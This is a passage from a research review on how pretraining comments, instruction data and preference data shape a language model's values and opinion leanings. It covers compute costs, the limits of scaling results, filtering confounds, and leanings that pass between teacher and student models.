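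The advantage from the comments in the risky dilemmas also depended on the instruction data. It no longer appeared when the researchers replaced the answers written in the style of the comments with the datasets' original answers. This is close to the toy case in which both sources are needed. A separate test showed that the assistant can draw on material from pretraining even when the instruction data leave it out. When the researchers removed every example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while a model trained without the comments never did.

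The experiment by Minder and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that post-training can't install values a model did not learn in pretraining. They post-trained the model with a single SFT stage of 300,000 short conversations and no preference optimisation. In *Value Drifts*, by contrast, deliberately slanted data moved stances a long way. The comments were also unusual because each followed the same special marker that later introduced the assistant's replies, so the model had a ready-made link between the two. Charity appeals have no such link to the assistant. None of the tests compared social groups.

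### Cost, scale and overlapping sources

Compute is the most obvious limit. Checking attribution scores required 270 retrained models, even though each had only 67 million parameters. Measured by parameters times tokens, each of the larger runs by Minder and colleagues took about nine times the compute of a smaller one. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens would take about 23 times the compute of one of those larger runs, and three repetitions of the eight-run design would need six pretraining runs of that size.

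Researchers could save most of this by changing only the last part of pretraining. But late comments did not change value priorities in the experiment with the constitution, so this shortcut might miss influences that build up slowly. The shortcut works better for direct effects on a narrow subject, as the study of Chinese state media found.

The other way to save compute is to train small models, which can also give misleading results. The 18-point advantage at the larger size was only about 2 points at the smaller one, where all five models performed similarly on the risky dilemmas. A team that trained only the smaller size would probably have reported that pretraining hardly affects such choices. Nobody can extrapolate from these results to a current chat model, because there were only two sizes and parameters and tokens increased together. A clear effect in a small model would show that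 a mechanism is possible, but a null result would be weak evidence about a large model.

Removing documents also removes facts along with attitudes. A filter that removes charity appeals also removes information about malaria, incomes and hospitals in Nigeria. If the gap then shrinks, the cause may be the loss of sympathetic attitudes or the loss of information about how much help a Nigerian patient needs. The partisan corpora have the same problem, because left-leaning and right-leaning outlets differ in both which events they cover and how they describe them. It is better to rewrite documents so that the tone changes but the facts stay, or to keep the original documents and add comments. In either case, the researcher should test the models' knowledge of each country alongside their valuations.

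The last difficulty, which more compute would not solve, is that the three kinds of data partly contain one another. Language models write many of the example answers and judge many of the preference pairs, and recent web text includes chatbot conversations. Liu and colleagues found that opinions can spread through answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Their pairs of teacher models, trained towards opposite groups, differed in their agreement scores by an average of 63 percentage points. The smaller student models trained on the teachers' answers differed by only 1.5 to 5.6 points, but preference optimisation can magnify a small difference. The leaning also reached students from other model families, so it can spread without the shared starting parameters that subliminal learning requires.

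Such borrowing can make even a well-controlled experiment hard to interpret. In the pretraining study, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote both the comments in the pretraining text and the matching instruction answers. The comments and answers may have worked together because they expressed the same values, or partly because the same model wrote them in a similar style.

If one earlier chatbot wrote both the original and the neutral instruction answers in the eight-run design, both versions could carry its leaning, and the comparison would then underestimate the effect of the instruction data. If a different chatbot wrote the neutral version, researchers may mistake a difference between the two companies' preference data for an effect of the instruction data. They can separate these possibilities by treating the writer of the answers as a fourth factor, with the prompts held fixed as Google DeepMind did,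 and by including answers written by people. This doubles the number of runs to sixteen. For pretraining, the equivalent control is a corpus collected before chatbots became common, but it would also lack everything people have written since then.
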